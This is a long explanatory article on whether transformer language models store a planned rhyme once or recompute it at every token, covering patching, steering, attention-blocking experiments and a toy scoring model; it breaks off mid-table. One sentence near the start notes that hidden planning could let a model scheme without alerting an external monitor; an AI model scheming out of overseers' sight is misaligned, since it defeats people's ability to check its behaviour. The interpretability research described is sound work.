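# Whether language models store a response plan once or recompute it at every token

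## What storing or recomputing a plan means in a transformer

A large language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure doesn't require the model to decide how a sentence will end before reaching the end. But some words must fit the text before them in a specific way. The second line of a couplet must end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the word after "an" must start with a vowel sound.

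Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and suits the carrot, and the comparison before it allows for an animal. The model may have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line and stored it where later steps can use it. It may instead derive the word again from the first line at every step. Or it may not represent "rabbit" at all until "like a starving" makes an animal a likely next word.

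Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting an external monitor. Anyone looking for the plan inside the model instead needs to know whether the model stores it in one place for a whole line or recomputes it at each word.

### Positions, layers and the cache

The language models discussed here are transformers, which compute a separate stack of activations at each token's position in the sequence. The stack begins with a vector that represents the token. Each layer adds to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position and layer is a hidden state.

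Two kinds of component add to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Write $h_p$ for the hidden state at position $p$ as it enters some layer. Leaving aside normalisation and the way the model encodes word order, a head multiplies $h_p$ by three matrices fixed in training, which gives a query $q_p = h_p W_q$, a key $k_p = h_p W_k$ and a value $v_p = h_p W_v$. The head compares the query at $p$ with the keys at every position up to $p$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values:

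$$\text{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{pj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key vector. Another matrix maps the result back into the residual stream at $p$. A later token "reading" an earlier position refers only to this weighted average. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

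The sum stops at $p$, so the computation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The model computes every hidden state at the newline after "grab it" before it chooses "His", and those states never change afterwards. If the model drifts from "rabbit" to some other ending halfway through the line, the drift can only appear at later positions. Depth also matters, because a head in layer 20 reads the hidden states that enter layer 20 at earlier positions and so can't read anything that first forms at the newline in layer 27.

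Because earlier hidden states stay fixed, their keys and values do too, and the software saves them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Whether the software uses this cache has no bearing on whether the model stores its plan or recomputes it.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with a cache, then again without one, reprocessing the entire text at each step. The outputs matched token for token on all six models, though generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. They matched because, as the formulas above show, keys and values are fixed functions of the hidden states, which are fixed functions of the text. The researchers also took the hidden states from a question about the capital of Australia and swapped them into a run on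 a question about France, one layer at a time. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. The architecture nearly guarantees this result, since the later layers have nothing else to work from, but it makes clear that a transformer has no separate compartment that could hold a plan.

Running a model with or without the cache is mathematically equivalent, but rounding on real hardware can make the outputs differ. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on grade-school maths problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without the cache, and every pair of outputs differed somewhere within 128 tokens. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result under 16-bit rounding and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. These changes disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. In a similar comparison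 in *InferScale* (2026), 9 of 18 cases were identical, 8 differed only in wording and 1 differed in substance. Experimenters therefore have good reason to run both arms of a comparison in the same way.

So a run without a cache recomputes the newline's hidden state at every step and gets the same value each time. If "rabbit" depended on that hidden state with the cache, it still does without it, just as recalculating a spreadsheet doesn't change which cells a formula refers to. The question about plans is therefore which computations at later positions depend on which earlier ones. Cached and uncached runs are equivalent only if nobody intervenes. If a researcher overwrites a hidden state, a cached run keeps the change but a fresh run from the text loses it, and many experiments on planning use this kind of intervention.

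### Three answers

Wu and colleagues built a small task that isolates the difference between storing and recomputing. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin toss, which determines whether the correct output is $x_n$ or the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer transformer could do this in two ways. The first layer could compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, even though that value doesn't help with the answer at $n$, and later positions could collect the ten sines already computed. Or the first layer could do nothing, and each later position could fetch the ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines itself.

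The trained model appears to have learned the first method. After layer one, a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the hidden states) could recover the sine of a position's own number but none of the sines from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues then trained a second model so that errors at later positions could not train earlier positions to compute anything for later use. When the sum came up 30 per cent of the time, this model had a normalised loss of 1.03, against 0.003 for the first model and 1.26 for always answering zero. In both methods, later positions use attention to read cached keys and values from earlier ones. The methods differ in whether those values contain a finished result or the information needed to compute it.

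A stored plan is a representation of future content that forms at one position and that later positions read and depend on. In the couplet, the newline's representation might encode "rabbit", and the computations at "hunger" and "like" might use it. Attention to the newline isn't enough to show that they depend on it, because a head can attend to a position without changing the output much. If the plan were stored there, changing the newline's representation while keeping everything else fixed would change the later words.

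If the model recomputes the plan, the positions of "hunger" and "like" each attend to the prompt's tokens ("carrot", "grab it" and the request for a couplet) and derive the ending from them. "Rabbit" might then be present at every position in the line, as it would be if each position had copied it from the newline. Finding "rabbit" at a late position therefore does not show whether the model stored the plan or recomputed it.

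The remaining possibility is that the text already written constrains what comes next. A model's output becomes part of its input, so, according to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), anything beyond the next token depends on both the prefix and what the model writes after it. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", those words alone make an animal the likely ending. But someone who had never seen the first line would more likely guess "wolf" or "dog" than "rabbit". In this couplet, the words of the second line therefore account for only part of the ending, and the rhyme has to come from elsewhere.

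Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, measured how strongly a line on its own indicates its rhyme sound. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model fill in the final word again. Every model they tried produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. This result is not evidence against a plan, because a plan may well have led the model to write a line that points to that rhyme, after which the plan would no longer be needed.

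Wu and colleagues also draw a distinction, between pre-caching and breadcrumbs, that is easy to confuse with the one between storing and recomputing a plan. In pre-caching, a model computes something at one position purely because it will help later, while breadcrumbs are features that help the present token and happen to help later ones too. Their small language models seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, though pre-caching was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports experiments on Google's Gemma 2 that again favoured breadcrumbs as the source of look-ahead. Wu's distinction concerns why training put a representation where it is, so a hidden state at the newline that helps choose "His" and also determines "rabbit" would be both a breadcrumb and a stored plan.

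### When later tokens keep reading the rhyme word

Information stored in the prompt is a difficult case. Maar and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and found two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 that are largely responsible for bringing the rhyme into the second line. Throughout that line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. The heads read information stored at those positions, but it is unclear whether that information counts as a plan.

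The hidden state at the last word of the line, "it", may not store a plan. It has to represent the word and how the line sounds because the layers there use that information. If the model reads the sound at a later token and then finds a word to match, it is using the sound as an input, just as the second method in the toy task uses the raw numbers. Under the definitions above, this is recomputation, even though it relies on a stored hidden state at every step. Every computation in a transformer relies on stored hidden states, so if reading one were enough to count as using a stored plan, every model would have a plan.

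A workable distinction is between representing what the prompt contains and representing what is still to come. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so if a state encodes only the sound, a later computation must choose between them. A state that favours "rabbit" over "habit" contains information that the word "it" does not determine, and it is a plan if later tokens depend on it. Lindsey and colleagues reported representations of both candidate words at the newline, before the second line began, which is why that position has drawn so much attention.

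The distinction between storing a plan and recomputing it is not always sharp. "This line ended in *-ight*" and "the next line should end in *-ight*" are different facts, but in a couplet the second follows from the first, and a single pattern of activity could represent both. Maar and colleagues treat a rhyme sound that they can manipulate at the line's last word as a planning representation. That is a reasonable reading, but editing an early layer at that position may amount to changing which word the model has read. The new ending would then also follow if the model recomputed its plan at every token.

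### Forward and backward planning

Research on planning in language models mostly uses two other terms, which don't correspond directly to the three answers. In forward planning, an early representation causes a particular later token or concept. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead up to the goal. The couplet involves forward planning if a "rabbit" representation causes the final word, and backward planning as well if that representation is why the model wrote "like a".

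Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen define forward and backward planning in much the same way. Hanna and Ameisen require evidence of causation, so being able to predict a future token from a model's hidden states is not enough. A probe could predict many tokens ahead in a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but nobody would say that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen also show how forward planning can occur without backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

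The main test case shows both forward and backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B, the largest model analysed in this way, represents "accountant" at the word "is", and this raises the probability of "an" over "a". This is planning by any fair definition, but it doesn't show whether the model stores the plan, because the representation sits at the same position that produces "an" and no later token has had to read it yet. At the next token, the model could fetch "accountant" from the position of "is" or derive it again from "financial records". The word "an" would help in either case, since it rules out "bookkeeper". Evidence of forward and backward planning therefore only partly answers whether models store or recompute plans, and evidence from short tasks helps least.

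The answer may also differ between models. Maar and colleagues found that editing the last word of the first line could redirect the rhyme in all 23 open models they tested, while editing the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead, even at the larger sizes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools had failed to detect it.

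The heads involved also depend on the task. The heads that carry rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions, where a head in layer 39 seems to matter more. The influence of the two rhyme heads can also change within a line. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect the next token only at certain points, usually late in the line. For example, they could have little effect while the model writes "His hunger" and a large effect two words later.

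A model can also use two routes at the same step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that take in images as well as text. The task is to write out letters from the panels of a picture, separated by commas. At each comma, the model has to keep track of which panel it has just dealt with. It can get this from the letter it has just written, because the hidden state there ties the letter to its panel, or it can find the letter in the picture again. When the researchers blocked the comma's attention to the written letter, the model repeated the letter in about 68 per cent of cases. It did not repeat the letter in the rest, as one would expect if the picture sometimes supplies the answer when the stored route fails.

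## What an edit to one position can and cannot show

Researchers use four interventions to find out whether a model stores its plan, recomputes it or relies on the text already written. They block the comma's attention to the written letter, replace a hidden state with one from a different run, add a vector to the hidden state at one position, or add a vector at every token. Only some of these interventions give different results in the three cases.

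### Four interventions

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one hidden state with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced state contains information about the landmark. The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the sentence, because only the language differs between the prompts.

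*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies couplets using pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The experimenters give the model the "fright" line, replace one state with its counterpart from the "fear" line, and count how often the second line then rhymes with "fear". If the model stores its plan at the newline, replacing the newline's state should change the rhyme. If it recomputes the plan, the second line should still rhyme with "fright", because later tokens can still read that word. If the preceding text constrains the ending, the ending should change only when the replacement changes the words before it.

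Maar and colleagues add a steering vector instead of patching. They average the hidden states at one position over 85 lines that end in one sound, do the same for another sound, and subtract. They multiply the difference by 1.5, to make up for imprecision in the estimate, and add it to the state at that position in a new line. A patch replaces everything in the state, including the topic and grammar of the line, whereas steering mostly leaves those unchanged. The predictions are the same as for patching, but the experimenter chooses the strength of the edit.

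A persistent edit adds the vector at every step. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models between emotions this way, shifting the state of every token at three layers throughout generation. A strong enough edit of this kind should change the ending whether the model stores a plan once or recomputes it at every token, because the edit changes the state from which the model picks each word.

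Attention blocking stops one position from attending to another without inserting a new activation. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this by setting the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. Given "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last token from attending to the company's name, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. They note that the method tests where information travels, not where the model stores it. In a couplet, blocking attention to the newline should break the rhyme if the plan is stored there, and blocking attention to the rhyme word should break it if later tokens recompute the plan from that word.

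Blocking attention between two positions in a single layer is rarely enough to stop information from passing between them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocks attention in the last two layers together. In a couplet, an early word of the second line could read the rhyme from the newline and pass it on to later words, so a proper test has to block all later tokens from attending to the newline.

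### A toy model

Suppose the first line ends in an "-ight" word and the alternative is "-ain". At some later token, a score $S$ decides which rhyme the model writes:

$$S = aW + bN$$

Here $W$ is the rhyme the token reads at the rhyme word and $N$ is the rhyme it reads at the newline. Each is +1 for "-ight" and −1 for "-ain", and a positive score produces "-ight". The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much the token relies on each position. In an ordinary run, an attention head in a middle layer copies the rhyme from the rhyme word to the newline, so $N = W$. If $a + b = 1$, the score equals $W$ whatever the individual weights are, so the model's output does not reveal how much the token relies on each position.

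If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the model uses a plan stored at the newline. Changing $N$ to −1 gives a score of −1, and the rhyme flips. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, later tokens go back to the rhyme word each time, so the same edit has no effect. The newline still holds a copy of the rhyme, so a probe would find it there. Ma and Rui report a readable rhyme but no effect from patching in most of the models they tested.

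Now let $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$. Editing the newline gives $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, so the rhyme stays the same even though the later token uses the newline. The effect of editing the rhyme word depends on the layer. An edit below the layer where the copying happens changes both $W$ and $N$, which gives a score of −1. An edit above that layer changes only $W$, which gives $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$, just enough to flip the rhyme.

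The words already written need a term of their own:

$$S = aW + bN + cT$$

$T$ is the rhyme that the second line so far points to, and it is zero before the line begins. Let $a = 0$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$. If an experimenter flips the newline before the first word, the score starts at −0.4, so the model begins a line that suits "-ain". $T$ then becomes −1 and the final score is −1. If the experimenter makes the same edit but forces the model to keep the words of the original line, $T$ stays at +1 and the final score is $-0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2$. The score of −1 includes all the later effects of the edit, while +0.2 reflects only its direct effect through what the last token reads from the newline. If the model chooses its own words and the experimenter restores the newline just before the last one, the score is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the line still ends in "-ain".

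The table gives the final score for each intervention with the original second line held fixed. The columns use $a = 0, b = 1$ for a stored plan, $a = 1, b = 0$ for recomputation, $a = 0.6, b = 0.4$ for a mixture, and $c = 1$ for a constraint carried entirely by the text.

| Intervention | Stored at the newline | Recomputed from the rhyme word | Mixture | Carried by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
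| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Swap the newline's state | −1 | +1 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Steer the newline at 1.5 times the natural difference | −2 | +1 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Swap the rhyme word's state before the copy | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Swap the rhyme word's state after the copy | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Block later tokens' attention to the newline | 0 | +1 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Block later tokens' attention to the rhyme word | +1 | 0 | +0.4 | +1 |
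| Block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Subtract 1.5 from the score at every later token | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The persistent edit in the last row gives the same result in every column, so its success doesn't favor any answer. An early edit to the rhyme word is almost as uninformative, because it flips the rhyme whether the model stores the plan at the newline, recomputes it or does some of each. The rows for the newline and for the rhyme word after the copy are the most useful.

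The blocking rows are a simplification. Attention weights add up to one, so when a head can no longer read the newline, the weight it gave the newline moves to other positions. If one head reads both the newline and the rhyme word, blocking the newline could send all of that head's weight to the rhyme word and bring the mixture's score back to +1.

### Why a failed edit is weak evidence

In the mixture, editing or blocking the newline alone leaves the rhyme in place, but this doesn't show that the newline plays no part in the rhyme. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. In a related case, one cause keeps another from acting. For example, a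 backup attention head may do nothing until someone disables the main one, so a test that leaves the main head intact can miss the backup.

One remedy is to edit both positions together. Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B, which kept rhyming when they blocked either the rhyme word or the newline but not when they blocked both. Mueller also recommends adding a signal as well as removing one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a circuit that needs only one of its two parts. Breaking one part of the working circuit changes nothing, but repairing one part of the broken circuit restores it. In the toy mixture, an experimenter could take a first line that sets no rhyme, so that $W = N = 0$, and write +1 at the newline. The score would rise to +0.4 and the line would lean towards "-ight", revealing a route that removal had missed.

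How the experimenter measures the outcome matters as much. Suppose the logits of the two rhymes (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) differ by five times the toy score. The unedited model then picks "-ight" about 99 per cent of the time, and swapping the newline in the mixture lowers this to about 73 per cent. An experimenter who always takes the most likely word would see no change, while one who samples many lines would see "-ain" in about a quarter of them.

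Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference because a measure that only records whether the answer changed can miss a part that contributes a lot without deciding the result. Mueller adds that redundant parts in neural networks usually add to one another, so each tends to have some measurable effect. At the time, nobody had shown a large language model in which several parts were each fully sufficient at once. A null result on a continuous measure is therefore stronger evidence that the edited position doesn't matter than an unchanged rhyme is, although later layers can compensate for part of an edit and shrink its measured effect.

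### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful swap at the newline shows that the output depends on the state there. It doesn't show whether that state holds a planned word or only the rhyme sound, which is all that $N$ holds in the toy model. A better test of a stored plan would use two first lines with the same rhyme but different likely endings, and check whether swapping the newline's state changes the ending from "rabbit" to "habit".

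The model may also respond to an inserted state without relying on that position in ordinary runs, a possibility Ma and Rui leave open in their conclusion. Suppose later tokens would respond to a rhyme at the newline, but the model never writes one there, so that $a = b = 1$ and $N = 0$. Blocking the newline then has no effect, and neither does swapping in the state from another ordinary run, where $N$ is also zero. A steering vector that sets $N$ to −2 still flips the rhyme. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the effect of inserting a signal depends on the difference between the two runs, while the effect of removing it depends on the value already present, and these quantities are generally unrelated. Success at both inserting and removing is therefore much better evidence than success at either alone.

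Editing a single direction in the hidden state can produce a misleading success even when both runs are ordinary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe two directions at right angles. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but has the same value in both runs. Swapping the state along either direction alone leaves the output unchanged. But if the runs differ by 2 along the first direction, swapping along the diagonal between the two moves the state by 1 along each. This gives the second direction a value it had in neither run, and the output changes.

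This happened in a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives something. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result in which swapping one direction in an MLP layer cut the logit difference between the names by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the layer's whole activation changed it by only 8 per cent. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole state can be a sign of an illusion but doesn't prove one, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect. Other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. For a question about one position, swapping the whole hidden state avoids the problem.

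Strength can also create a success. If the natural difference between the two rhymes at the newline is 2, steering at $m$ times that difference gives the toy model (without the text term) a score of

$$S = a + b(1 - 2m) = 1 - 2mb$$

The rhyme flips once $m$ exceeds $1/(2b)$. At the natural strength, $m = 1$, the newline must have more than half the weight for the rhyme to flip. At $m = 1.5$, which Maar and colleagues used, more than a third is enough, so patching and steering give different results for the mixture in the table. At $m = 20$, editing a newline with only 5 per cent of the weight flips the rhyme completely.

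Real models are less regular than this, because adding a vector to a state changes its key as well as its value, so the edit alters both how much later tokens attend to the position and what they get from it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, adding a suitable vector at one existing token gives an attention head exactly the output it would have had if another token had been added to the prompt. The proof covers one head at one layer with the rest of the context held fixed, but it suggests that a single-position edit could work like an extra instruction, which the model may follow without having had a plan of its own at that position.

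### Controls

A steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance may stop the model from writing its original rhyme. Patching needs a similar check. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and neither often produced the new rhyme. Counting the new rhyme is important because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, a logit difference can also move when the patch damages the model and makes its original answer less likely. Experimenters should therefore look at both answers separately.

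Editing other positions shows whether the effect is specific to the position under test. In Gemma 3, the comma between the rhyme word and the newline is a separate token, so it is a natural comparison. Neighbouring positions can give quite different results. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), researchers tried to move the correct answer from A to B as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote multiple-choice questions. Steering at the second-to-last token of the prompt worked better and more reliably than steering at the last one. Blocking attention links needs the same kind of check. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares ten kinds of link and blocks the other kinds in the same layers as controls, because blocking changes the model's computation and not just its input.

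Strength sweeps are needed because the tolerable strength depends heavily on where the edit is made. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that text becomes corrupted beyond a critical strength. Its largest multiplier for Gemma was 50 at the last prompt token but only 3 when the edit covered every token, and for LLaMA the figures were 80 and 3. Comparing a single-position edit with a persistent one at the same multiplier is therefore of little use. A sweep also finds the smallest edit that works, which in the toy model gives the weight $b$ directly.

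Experimenters should run the edit both with the later text free to change and with it held fixed. Zhu and Zhu distinguish three ways steering can affect a later token. It can change earlier states that the token reads, change the token's own state directly, or change the words written in between. Holding the words fixed removes the third effect, and editing only the prompt removes the second. Any remaining effect comes from the edited position, including through the hidden states of the words in between.

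The last control checks whether the intermediate words change. Maar and colleagues fed the model the couplets it had written without steering, which also holds the text fixed, and compared its predictions at each token of the second line with and without the steering vector. They counted the tokens where the most likely next word changed, and those where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, exceeded 1. They also let the steered model write freely and measured which rhyme each second line suggests on its own, as they had for unsteered lines. If the lines often suggest the new rhyme, their earlier words have changed to suit it. An edit that changes only the final word shows forward planning at most. Changes to the earlier words are evidence of backward planning, but a model that rereads the rhyme word at every token could produce them too,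 so the check works only alongside edits that test the newline separately from the rhyme word.

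## Editing a planned rhyme at a single position

The first editing experiments used a couplet about a carrot. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that a change at a single newline could replace the last word of the next line in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers have since tried similar edits on open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

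To find something to edit, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which stands in for Claude's MLP layers and represents their computation with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features raised the activity of which others on the way to the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph. The graph describes the stand-in, which uses Claude's own attention patterns and needs error terms wherever the two models differ. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

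Tracing back from "rabbit" in the carrot couplet led the researchers to the newline before the second line. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activated features at the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then contributed to "say rabbit" features at the token just before the final word. A stored plan would need this order, with the model representing the sound first, then a choice of words, and using that choice at a later token. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for rhyme and meaning at the last step to favour "rabbit".

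To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They made this edit one token at a time and measured the probability that the final word would change. The word changed only when they edited the newline.

Nothing in the first line points to "green", so a model that recomputed the ending from "carrot" and "grab it" could not have arrived at that word. Later tokens must have received it from the newline. The sweep also rules out the simpler explanation that the injected feature merely raised the chance of writing "green" next, because the feature should then have worked best just before the last word.

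The sweep doesn't show whether Claude also uses information from the rhyme word. It changed features for whole words but not the features for sound at "it", and Maar and colleagues note that the Anthropic team did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. The sweep also doesn't show how much the newline contributes. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original paper gives no numerical strength for the steering, and in the toy model of the previous section, a strong enough edit flips the rhyme even when the newline has little weight.

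The planned word also shaped the words before it. In a second graph, traced back from "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this transition to one that suits "habit". When the researchers let Claude rewrite the whole line with the edit in place, taking 500 samples per experiment, Claude restructured the line to reach the new ending.

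They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the "green" edit produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They list one line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

The 70 per cent measures how readily later tokens use a word injected at the newline, not how often Claude puts one there by itself. An injected word could take effect even in one of the many poems where the researchers found no planned word.

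### Steering 23 open models

Training a CLT for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude, so Maar and colleagues used the simpler steering vectors described earlier. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-air", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They tested the vectors on 20 held-out lines per family, with 50 second lines per test line, giving 1,000 steered couplets for each of 20 pairs of families. The 23 models they tested come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair, they tried the available layers and positions and kept the combination that worked best, so the headline rates are best-case results for each model.

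Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the original one, except in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed least well without steering.

Steering also changed the words leading up to the new rhyme. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original right after "above", several words before the rhyme. To measure this across models, the researchers applied their regeneration metric, the fill-in test described earlier, to the steered couplets. The test recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as it recovers the original rhyme from unsteered lines, so the edit had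 changed the wording of the line as well as its last word.

In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline worked in the middle layers, though slightly less well than steering at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues conjecture that some of the information bypasses the newline, since later tokens can still read the original sound from the rhyme word itself. Editing the rhyme word in a low layer avoids this problem because the newline then copies the edited sound.

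Their attention-blocking experiment supports the conjecture. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme without access to either one of the two positions, but the regeneration rate reached its highest values only when both were available. Each position therefore contributes something the other doesn't fully replace.

In Gemma 2 9B the researchers also found how the newline edit reaches later words. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked at tokens around the middle of the second line where the steered and unsteered predictions diverged sharply. At one such token they measured the logit difference between the first words of two continuations. After a first line ending in "brick", the unsteered model favoured "every trick" over "sun and rain" by 2.6, while the steered model favoured "sun and rain" by 5.48. The researchers then removed the steering and gave only the two rhyme heads, in layers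 30 and 31, the outputs they would have had under steering. The model now favoured "sun and rain" by 4.61, so the two heads recovered

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59, 93 and 66 per cent. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads bring in into particular words. Four couplets are few, and the researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect, so these figures needn't hold for the whole line.

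These results don't show whether the newline encodes a specific word or only a sound. Maar and colleagues tested this by steering between words that rhyme with each other. They collected first lines that led the model to end the couplet in "night" at least 80 per cent of the time, and others that did the same for "light". They used the difference between the newline states of the two sets as a steering vector, which they applied after a line ending in "tight". It changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, less than rhyme-family steering achieved. Only a handful of lines passed the filter. The vector may also encode the topic of those lines, and a topic such as darkness would make "night" more likely even if the model had not planned the word. So the newline in Gemma 3 27B may encode some information about the word, but it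 mostly encodes the sound.

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features, much as a CLT does for MLP layers. One such feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B fires on words that rhyme with "night" and at the newline after a first line with that rhyme. In a sample of 100 couplets, it did not fire at the newline after the second line, which has the same rhyme. The feature therefore seems to mark a rhyme that is still due, because it should have fired at both newlines if it simply recorded how the last line ended. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the rhyming words but not at the newline, and steering at the newline doesn't work in that model either.

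### How the rhyme moves in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui used probes and patching to find the layer at which the information leaves the rhyme word.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets and had each model complete the second lines. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word, each from the hidden state at one position and layer, and tested them on the other 200. The final word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, so as a control they trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text. These did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, probes at the first line's rhyme word and at the newline did far better than guessing, and better than probes at the first words of the second line.

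The newline's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The newline had no clear advantage in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but it did in the largest model of each family. Based on the probes alone, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would appear to have a plan at the newline.

Patching gave a different result. The researchers used five pairs of first lines whose last words have similar meanings but different sounds: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The patch therefore mainly swaps the sound. They replaced the state at the rhyme word or the newline, one layer at a time, and sampled 20 versions of the second line for each pair.

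In Gemma 3 27B, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word stayed effective across the layers, and patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

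They also patched all layers at once, which avoids the risk of testing the wrong layer. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme.

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
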